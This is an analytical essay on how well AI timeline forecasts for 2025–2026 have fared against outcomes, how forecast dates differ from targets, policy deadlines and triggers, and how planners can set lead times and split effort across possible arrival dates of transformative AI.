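A timeline's smaller milestones can be checked sooner, and there are more of them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and estimated a pace for each. A pace of 1 means progress matched the scenario's speed, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. If AI took twelve months to make the progress the scenario expects in nine, the pace would be 0.75.

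In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures and averaging method.

Dividing the scenario's waiting times by the pace gives new dates. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 65%, those waits become 32 and 51 months, which moves the events to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in later years, and after adjusting for this they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

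The average combines some very different results.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, in mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes in a footnote that 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. To avoid giving computing power too much weight, it averages within categories first, which gives 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The choice of average therefore matters as much as the later revision from 65% to 75%. When Lifland and colleagues regraded the scenario in August, they also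 dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two gradings don't cover the same list.

The length of coding task AI can handle grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a curve they had published that contained an error.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmarks and data-centre construction, and that AI's speed-up of AI research was only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The 17% also understates how much the speed-up grew during 2025. AI Futures Project (2026) explained to a reader that the scenario's starting estimate of the speed-up was too high because METR had not yet published its study of programmers. By late 2025, the speed-up had only reached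 the level assumed for early 2025.

This weak point had become a strength by November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. One grading is therefore a poor basis for extrapolation, and the assumption of a constant pace is convenient but has little support.

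The scenario's descriptions are harder to grade than its numbers. Its authors judged most of the descriptions for 2025 to be on schedule. But the scenario gave the leading company a three-to-nine-month lead over its rivals, and the real lead was two months at most. As of August 2026, the authors also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens in the scenario by mid-2026. They assigned these grades themselves, though they published the numerical ones in a spreadsheet anyone can check. One reader commented that claims about whether a model is "aligned" can't be graded until something goes wrong.

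People other than the forecaster can grade a model's inputs long before its forecast date. Scott Alexander did this in a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report. He found that Cotra came close on company spending and the price of computing power, but she estimated that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Her estimate came mainly from one study of an easy task, on which researchers had already made most of the simple gains. An error that large would have made her dates much too late even if every other input had been right.

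### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts of 421 people who took an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025. Most respondents with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
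| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They did well on benchmarks and worse on effects outside the laboratory, with errors in both directions. Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, 30% for weapons of mass destruction and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to say much about skill.

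The most useful finding for judging timelines is that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect a late date without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, disagrees with Lifland largely about how much we can learn from benchmarks, so both could forecast next year's scores perfectly and still disagree about timelines.

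The superforecasters in Todd's comparison had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd also scored his own August 2025 forecast for FrontierMath, which was 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. LEAP's experts, whose forecasts appear in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), had given even odds that the score would reach 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

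Three of the five outcomes fell within Todd's stated ranges, and AI progressed much faster than he expected on the other two. He blames two mistakes. He placed his forecasts halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also thought about benchmark scores in the wrong units. On the steady logarithmic curve he describes, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

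Many of these forecasts depended on whether the faster trend would last. A forecaster who got that wrong would miss on several measures at once, so five such misses are closer to one mistake than to five. They are good evidence that many people underestimated the recent trend, but weaker evidence that the same people will predict dates that are too late for everything else.

Before LEAP's survey had closed, AI had matched or nearly matched its median forecasts for METR's time-horizon test at the end of 2026. The survey opened on 20 April, when the figure was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours and came within half an hour of the medians for experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours), with more than seven months left in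 the year.

The experts had in effect assumed a doubling time of about seven months. If task length had kept doubling every 135 days, as Ryan Greenblatt reported for 2025, it would have reached about five and a half hours by December. Their medians would therefore have been too low even without the jump from Mythos.

### Famous problems in mathematics

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance of this within 27 years, by around 2050. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, the median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd.

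Less than two years later, AI solved one. Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The work reportedly took up to 10,000 AI agents. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for checking proofs by computer, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

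The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late. How bad this error is depends on the width of their distributions, which the median doesn't show. A lognormal forecast with a median 29 years away and a sigma of 1 gives arrival within two years a 0.4% chance, for a log score of 5.6. With a sigma of 2, the chance is 9% and the score is a much better 2.4.

Other forecasters gave probabilities, which are easier to judge. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more for 2040 and a quarter gave 30% or less. The panel's median for 2027 was 10%, which gives a Brier score of 0.81. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap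 between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

Only 17 people had forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), and their median was December 2035. That question requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so his proof might not count, and the question could stay open for some time after mathematicians have accepted the results. Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* had no deadline, and in December 2024 its 225 forecasters put the chance at 40%. That forecast looks good now, but it was compatible with almost any timeline because the next solution might have been decades away.

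This result is a good reason to distrust the survey's late dates, but not to subtract 28 years from all of them. The 2023 respondents put high-level machine intelligence 24 years away and the solution of a Millennium-type problem 27 years away. They apparently expected machines to outperform people at every task before solving such a problem. The solution came first, so they were wrong about the order of events as well as the speed. Mathematics may have been easier for AI than they thought because a computer can check a proof, which gives AI a clear signal to learn from. Research on biology or company strategy offers much less feedback of this kind.

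### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Company leaders' claims are often too vague to score, but one claim from Anthropic comes close to a proper forecast. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, the company said it expected that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It used the term for systems with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Dario Amodei, in a fuller description, adds that the AI can work on its own for days or weeks and that its developer can run millions of copies.

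Redwood Research replied in autumn 2025 that Anthropic's forecast was only about 6% likely to come true. To make the forecast testable, Redwood Research defined it as three abilities: automating AI research almost entirely, most remote scientific research within a given company, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously has none of these abilities by the start of July 2027, the forecast will clearly have failed. Anthropic gave no probability, and its wording varied between "we expect" and "could", so Redwood Research assumed about 50%.

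If powerful AI arrives on time, the Brier scores will be 0.25 for Anthropic and 0.88 for Redwood Research. If it doesn't, they will be 0.25 and 0.004. A reader undecided between the two forecasts would become 89% confident in Anthropic's if the AI arrives on time and 35% confident in it if not. A miss would be only modest evidence against the company's view, unless its forecast was meant as something much closer to certainty.

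The forecast window is still open in early December 2026. The claim doesn't require Anthropic to have released the system or changed the economy with it. The year's proofs suggest that AI has reached the required level in mathematics, but it is much less clear whether AI has reached it in most other disciplines.

Redwood Research also sketched the path to expect if Anthropic was right: AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and would fully automate their work by December. METR's November estimate implies that Anthropic's researchers were working perhaps four to six times as fast, so this part of the sketch no longer looks far-fetched. Redwood Research had expected engineers to be only about twice as fast by early 2027, which now seems too low. But the final steps are the hardest, and even Lifland and colleagues gave only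 a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, with presumably little of that probability in the first months of 2027. A probability above 6% but well below 50% seems justified today.

Amodei had also expected AI to write 90% of code by sometime between June and September 2025, but Redwood Research judged that it had not. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts this as a miss, along with Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's of AI agents joining the workforce that year. Only one of the site's five settled forecasts came true. Because the site picks the most publicized predictions and uses AI models to check the verdicts, its hit rate is weak evidence of how well leaders forecast in general.

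Todd's assessment is more favorable mostly because it treats lateness differently. If forecasts are scored only as hits or misses, one that comes true eight months late is a miss. Todd's rule of thumb, which covers only near-term claims, was that whatever leaders said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. By that standard, they did better than the people who expected it to take years.

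### From benchmarks to transformation

Most forecasts that have resolved concern test scores, revenue and mathematics. A forecaster can be right about all of these and still be wrong about transformative AI if good scores don't lead to large changes in the world.

There are good reasons to expect some gap between benchmark performance and real-world usefulness. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar point about the software tasks behind the time-horizon figures, which don't involve limited resources, incomplete information or coordination with others. Epoch AI also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at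 the slower rate people with long timelines predict.

Revenue is the main evidence against him, since customers pay for usefulness. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, far more than even respondents with short timelines had expected. Older Metaculus forecasts, by contrast, had overestimated economic indicators to some extent and underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

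Todd reports no large effects on GDP or employment so far. Todd and most other forecasters had expected this, so it is only weak evidence for the sceptics. Suppose someone with a short timeline gave a 90% chance of no large effect by now, and someone with a long timeline gave 99%. The observation would lower an undecided reader's confidence in the short timeline from 50% to 48%. An absence of large effects will be stronger evidence in a few years if AI can do most remote work by then.

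To tell the two views apart sooner, we would need measures on which they already disagree. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on AI's use in the real world, partly because forecasters have had so little to extrapolate from. One such measure is the share of work tasks that people do with AI's help. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison expected 4% at the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%. Todd expects 12% by 2027.

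## How does a forecast date differ from a policy deadline?

A forecast states what someone believes will happen, so it makes sense to score it. Many dates in AI news are instead targets, by which an organisation aims to achieve something, or policy deadlines, by which a rule, institution or safeguard must be in place. Some plans replace the date with a trigger, a capability that sets off an agreed action once someone observes or expects it.

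A forecast date is when someone expects a milestone to be reached, which is easy to confuse with a policy deadline or a company's goal for the same year. Lifland and colleagues are forecasting when they give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028 begins. OpenAI has a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Illinois has set a policy deadline by requiring audits of large AI developers starting in 2028.

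| Kind | Current example | What it means if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Superhuman AI Researcher "likely" in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Evidence against the forecasters' beliefs |
| Target | OpenAI's automated AI researcher by March 2028 | The company missed its goal |
| Policy deadline | Independent audits in Illinois from 2028 | A developer broke the law, or the state didn't enforce it |
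| Trigger | Anthropic's extra safeguards once AI progress doubles in pace | The company didn't notice in time, or noticed and didn't act |

### OpenAI's research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals for automating AI research. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported that the company was "tracking toward" an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028.

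OpenAI says it met the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge that it had met the goal.

The published evidence makes the claim plausible but doesn't settle it. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. That is compatible with working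 "under human direction", but the definition doesn't limit how much direction an intern may need. The main text of the post gives no success rate that would have counted as a pass, so an outsider can't really check the claim.

Even a clear success would be weak evidence of how well OpenAI forecasts, because a company can add staff and computing power to meet a target, or choose an easy one to begin with. How to interpret a success also depends on how likely OpenAI thought it was. If OpenAI privately gave the intern a 90% chance of arriving on time, progress has been about as fast as it expected. If it gave 20%, progress has been much faster than expected, and the 2028 goal may now be too cautious.

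For the same reason, the March 2028 target does not show that OpenAI expects slower progress than Lifland and colleagues do. The company may have picked a date it was fairly sure of meeting. The milestones also differ, because OpenAI's automated researcher would work under human supervision. Targets and forecasts are easy to confuse. In one sentence, eWeek calls the two dates "deadlines" and describes Altman as "predicting" the systems.

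Some targets come with a rough probability. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and says the company had "moderate confidence" of success, because it had a technical path in mind but research is hard to predict. The phrase is vague, but it shows that the company saw a real chance of missing the date. Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

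### Deadlines in law and diplomacy

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In Illinois, annual independent audits of large frontier developers begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

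Neither date appears to come from a forecast. State laws often take effect on 1 January, and the later start for audits presumably gives companies and auditors time to prepare. Whether 2028 is soon enough depends heavily on which forecast one believes. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI could well outperform top experts at virtually everything before the first audit. The LEAP experts think AGI is unlikely even by 2039, so on their view Illinois has plenty of time. Audits can also be useful well before AI reaches either milestone, for example by checking protections against cyberattacks.

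UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global deadline at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged countries to develop a framework within a year and to set up independent oversight. The UN's news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), quotes him as asking them to "begin discussions". Starting talks is a much smaller commitment than finishing them within a year, and his call doesn't bind countries to do either.

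Guterres gave reasons for acting soon, but not a forecast. He mentioned warnings from AI developers, recent outages and cyberattacks, and AI systems that behaved in ways their developers hadn't expected. The one-year deadline is probably a political judgement about what sounds urgent but achievable. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to follow up. November 2027 falls within the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, so on their forecast that system could easily arrive before the framework.

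### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework, includes a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that AI improves as much in one year as it would have in two. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

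The trigger applies if the company will "observe or expect" the doubling. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, it had said in the safety documentation for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one the direction of the company's research.

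Anthropic therefore acted on a forecast, but published too little of it for outsiders to score. Zinner notes that the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

There is still a good reason to count expectations, because benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind the tested models is over. Anthropic acknowledged on 2 November that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. A company that waits for observed results adds this delay to the time it needs to build safeguards.

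The estimates were also too close to the threshold to settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. In August Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated that the report's figures implied 1.97. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. In November METR estimated a factor of about two, but Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

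The consequences of meeting the threshold are even less exact. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity, use AI to look for security threats from employees and AI systems, and assess its models' alignment more systematically. These plans do not commit it to slowing down. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. In November, it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

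### From a distribution to a deadline

To turn a forecast into a deadline, a planner must also know how long a measure takes to work (its lead time) and decide how large a chance of being late is tolerable. Let F(t) be the chance that the milestone arrives within t years, and let L be the lead time in years. A measure begun s years from now is ready after s + L years, so the chance that it comes too late is F(s + L). The latest acceptable start is therefore L years before the date at which F reaches the tolerable chance.

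In the six-year example, suppose a measure takes four years to prepare. If work begins now, the chance that the measure will be ready too late is Φ(ln(4/6)), or 34%. If work begins in two years, the measure will be ready at the forecaster's median date, and the chance of being late rises to 50%. A government that will tolerate only a 10% chance of being late needs the measure ready within 1.7 years, so it should have begun work 2.3 years ago.

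| Tolerable chance of being late | Measure must be ready within | Latest start if it takes one year | Latest start if it takes four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 years | In 0.7 years | 2.3 years ago |
| 20% | 2.6 years | In 1.6 years | 1.4 years ago |
| 34% | 4 years | In 3 years | Now |
| 50% | 6 years | In 5 years | In 2 years |

If the median forecast is six years away, someone who treats it as the deadline will conclude that a measure that takes four years can wait for two. That is correct only if a 50% chance of finishing too late is acceptable. In Forethought's essay, Toby Ord compares officials who plan around their preferred timeline to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

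A measure may still be well worth paying for even if its required start date has passed. A four-year measure begun today has a 66% chance of being ready in time. But a government that tolerates only a 10% chance of being late can't rely on that measure alone. It needs a quicker substitute or some way of delaying the milestone.

Seen from today, waiting two years to begin a four-year measure raises the chance that it will be late from 34% to 50%. This increase is easy to underestimate because, if the two years pass without the milestone, the forecaster will then calculate a chance of only 42%. That figure leaves out the 14% chance that the milestone would arrive during the wait.

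If we add a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives, the chance that the four-year measure is late falls from 34% to 27%. The strict deadline moves only from 1.7 years to 1.9, because a deadline set with a low tolerance depends on the earliest part of the distribution.

Lead times are uncertain too, and this matters most for quick measures. If a measure's lead time has a median of one year but is as uncertain as the milestone date, with a sigma of 1, the chance of being late is 10%, up from 4% when the lead time is exactly one year. With a median of four years, the same uncertainty raises the chance only from 34% to 39%. A planner who is not very worried about a one-year project should therefore check how often such projects overrun.

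The planner also has to pick the right milestone. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Security for those weights therefore has to be ready before that system exists. A plan based on the date of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or on LEAP's date for AGI, would set the security deadline too late.

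### How long real measures take

Anthropic's work on finding jailbreaks took seven and a half months, about three months less than the company had allowed. Its policy also calls for better testing of this kind at the research threshold, and the testing was ready a month before Anthropic declared that threshold met. If the company had waited for the declaration to start, the same seven and a half months of work would have ended in late June 2027.

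That was a project inside one company, with a technical path already in view. International verification is usually far slower, and a deadline for agreeing on a text doesn't determine when inspectors start work. After more than a decade of negotiation, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors, opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. If countries agreed on Guterres's framework by November 2027 and it took as long to come into force as the convention did after opening for signature, it would start in early 2032. The wait could be shorter, because a framework needn't be a treaty and fear might speed governments up.

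Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have a real impact, and he sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI by then. He used to think it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A 20% chance of being too late is acceptable for a book, but would be alarming for a safeguard that everything else depended on.

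Some government measures could be much faster. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require American companies to pace AI development "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time". Even if the government could issue the legal order that quickly, it would probably need longer to arrange checks that companies obey it.

### Delaying the milestone instead

If a safeguard can't be ready in time, another option is to slow AI down. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In the six-year example, delaying AI by one year would reduce from 34% to 24% the chance that a four-year measure comes too late.

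Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A developer would have to wait before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to build better models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. The rule combines a trigger with a waiting period, since each new model would start the wait without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous.

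In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time such rules would gain.

| Measure | Median delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Median delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

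The delay is longer for the later milestone, probably because each new generation of models is delayed again. Lifland's estimate for the longer period assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only significantly better models, so a company could avoid some of the delay by improving its research model in small steps.

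Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. The company also postponed one large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

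A delay of a few months matters more when the milestone is near. In the six-year example, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would reduce the chance that a four-year measure is late from 34% to between 30% and 32%. The same delay could easily decide whether a project finishes in time if it needs eight more months and the milestone may be only a year away.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a larger delay that starts on a fixed date. From January 2027, companies would limit the share of their computing power that goes to making AI more capable, and would use more of it for customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They don't think a year is likely to be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. In the formula, the cap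 is a quick measure that gives a slower one more lead time.

### Dates or triggers?

A fixed date is easy to plan around. Developers in New York know when their reporting duties begin, and nobody has to decide first whether AI has passed a threshold. But the date stays the same when the evidence changes. METR's November findings substantially changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but the audits in Illinois will still begin in 2028 unless legislators amend the law.

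A trigger responds to events, but it leaves only the time between the warning and the milestone to act. In the earlier model, AI first automates coding and then advances to matching top experts, with a median of three years for each stage. A measure that takes four years to put in place has about a 21% chance of missing the second milestone if work starts today, and a 61% chance if work starts only when AI has automated coding. With that later start, the chance is 14% for a measure that takes one year and under 1% for one that takes three months. Triggers therefore suit actions that take weeks much better than institutions that take years to build.

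Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a similar point about rules that halt a company only when auditors find its argument for a model's safety unconvincing. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may have weaker brakes than expected. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a dangerously capable model, so auditors would have to make contestable judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue. This seems a strong objection to triggers that depend on a safety verdict. It is weaker against a simple waiting period, though someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" better.

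Triggers also need a test that can measure the capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. (METR's usual figure is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so it is much longer than the 80% figures quoted earlier.) If a rule had taken effect at 40 hours, METR could not have said reliably whether a model had reached that threshold.

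A trigger can work quickly but do little to slow research overall. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI saw preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted work on the model to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but increases for other models made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction may well have made work on Astra safer, which was its purpose, but a government that copied it would do little to slow AI development.

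Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research requires verified reports of how companies use their computing power. This includes a rule that delays the internal use of new models, because a company could break it on unmonitored hardware. Larsen and Dean's cap, which has a fixed start date, needs the same reports. A planner who wants either a cap or a waiting period in 2027 should therefore include the time needed to set up verified reporting in the lead time.

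A rule can also take effect on a fixed date or when a trigger is met, whichever comes first. In the six-year example, a rule that starts in three years has a 24% chance of being late. If a trigger would bring it into force in time in two-thirds of those cases, the chance falls to 8%. The trigger will also cause some false alarms, and the preparation has to be finished before it is met.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, described a measure of this kind at the November summit. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's AI models in an emergency, she said it should, and that this had to be a condition of the sale. Barbados would negotiate the contract in advance, so that in an emergency the government would only have to use the switch.

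## How should preparation be divided between early and late arrival?

A government planning one safeguard can decide what chance of being late it will accept and set its deadline accordingly. Most people and organisations that want to prepare for transformative AI must instead divide limited money and staff between work that helps soon and work that would help more but takes years. The best division depends on the whole distribution of arrival dates, because a project that finishes too late may achieve nothing.

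### Two projects

Suppose a planner can carry out only one of two projects. Project A yields 1 unit of benefit after one year, and project B yields 3 units after five years. Each yields its benefit only if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. In the six-year example, AI has a 96% chance of arriving after year one and a 57% chance of arriving after year five. The expected benefit is therefore 0.96 for A and 1.72 for B (3 × 0.572).

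Suppose two planners use the same forecast, and each treats a date close to its median as certain. The first picks year 4, so she values B at nothing and chooses A, giving up almost half of the expected value available to her. The second picks year 6, so he values B at 3. He chooses the better project, but only by luck. He would also prefer B to a one-year project that pays 2, even though that project has a higher expected value, 1.93.

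If one team could do both projects in turn, it should start with A, even though B is worth more. The expected value is 2.46 if A comes first and 2.22 if B does. Starting with A delays B by one year, which reduces the expected value by 0.22, while starting with B delays A by five years, which reduces it by 0.46.

A large funder or a government can also split its effort. Suppose A and B are two kinds of work, and each doubling of the effort spent on either adds a fixed amount of value, proportional to that work's expected value above. The best split then has the same ratio as those expected values, with 36% of the effort going to A and 64% to B.

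So far a success counts the same whenever AI arrives, but work may make more difference if AI comes early. Suppose every success counts m times as much if AI arrives within five years. B never succeeds in those cases, so its value stays at 1.72. A has a 39% chance of succeeding before an early arrival and a 57% chance of succeeding before a later one, so its value is 0.39m + 0.57. A is worth more than B once m exceeds about 2.9.

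| Leverage if AI arrives within five years | Value of A | Value of B | Best share of effort for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.72 | 36% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.72 | 44% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.72 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.53 | 1.72 | 60% |

The multiplier needed to favor A depends on the definition of "early". If "early" means within six years, B sometimes produces its benefit before an early arrival too, and the multiplier has to reach 4.1. If it means within ten years, no multiplier is large enough, because B then gains more from the leverage than A does. Someone can therefore believe that early arrival deserves extra weight and still be right to choose a five-year project.

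### Ord's case for planning across the whole range

Toby Ord's Forethought essay starts from two responses to uncertainty that he considers mistakes, both common among policymakers. One is to adopt whichever credible date is most convenient. The other is to wait until the date becomes clearer. Ord thinks it is very unlikely to become clearer before AI is already transforming the world, when only blunt, hurried responses would be left.

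He wants governments, civil society and academics to hedge more against early arrival, giving it more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks people who already work on making the transition go well hedge strongly already, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is working on, but he notices many more appeals for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones.

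Ord describes how different the world might be if AI arrived in 2035. The leading companies could be new ones, perhaps because a bursting financial bubble had ruined the first movers. China would have had thirteen years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls. Unemployment might be in double digits, which would make the public far more willing to regulate AI. People who had warned about AI might also have lost their influence, because years had passed without the effects they described.

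Because transformative AI might arrive late, Ord would put less effort into plans tailored to today's companies and politicians, and would be slower to compromise his values to please them. He would avoid statements that will look discredited if AI comes late, and spend less time following daily news about which company is ahead. He would also be more open to policies that have no chance of passing today.

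Late arrival also leaves time for projects that take years to grow. In 2009, Ord helped launch Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also cites AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found as a field ten years ago and which now employs hundreds of people. Ord chose these successes in hindsight, so they show how much a new organisation or field can achieve, but not how often one achieves that much.

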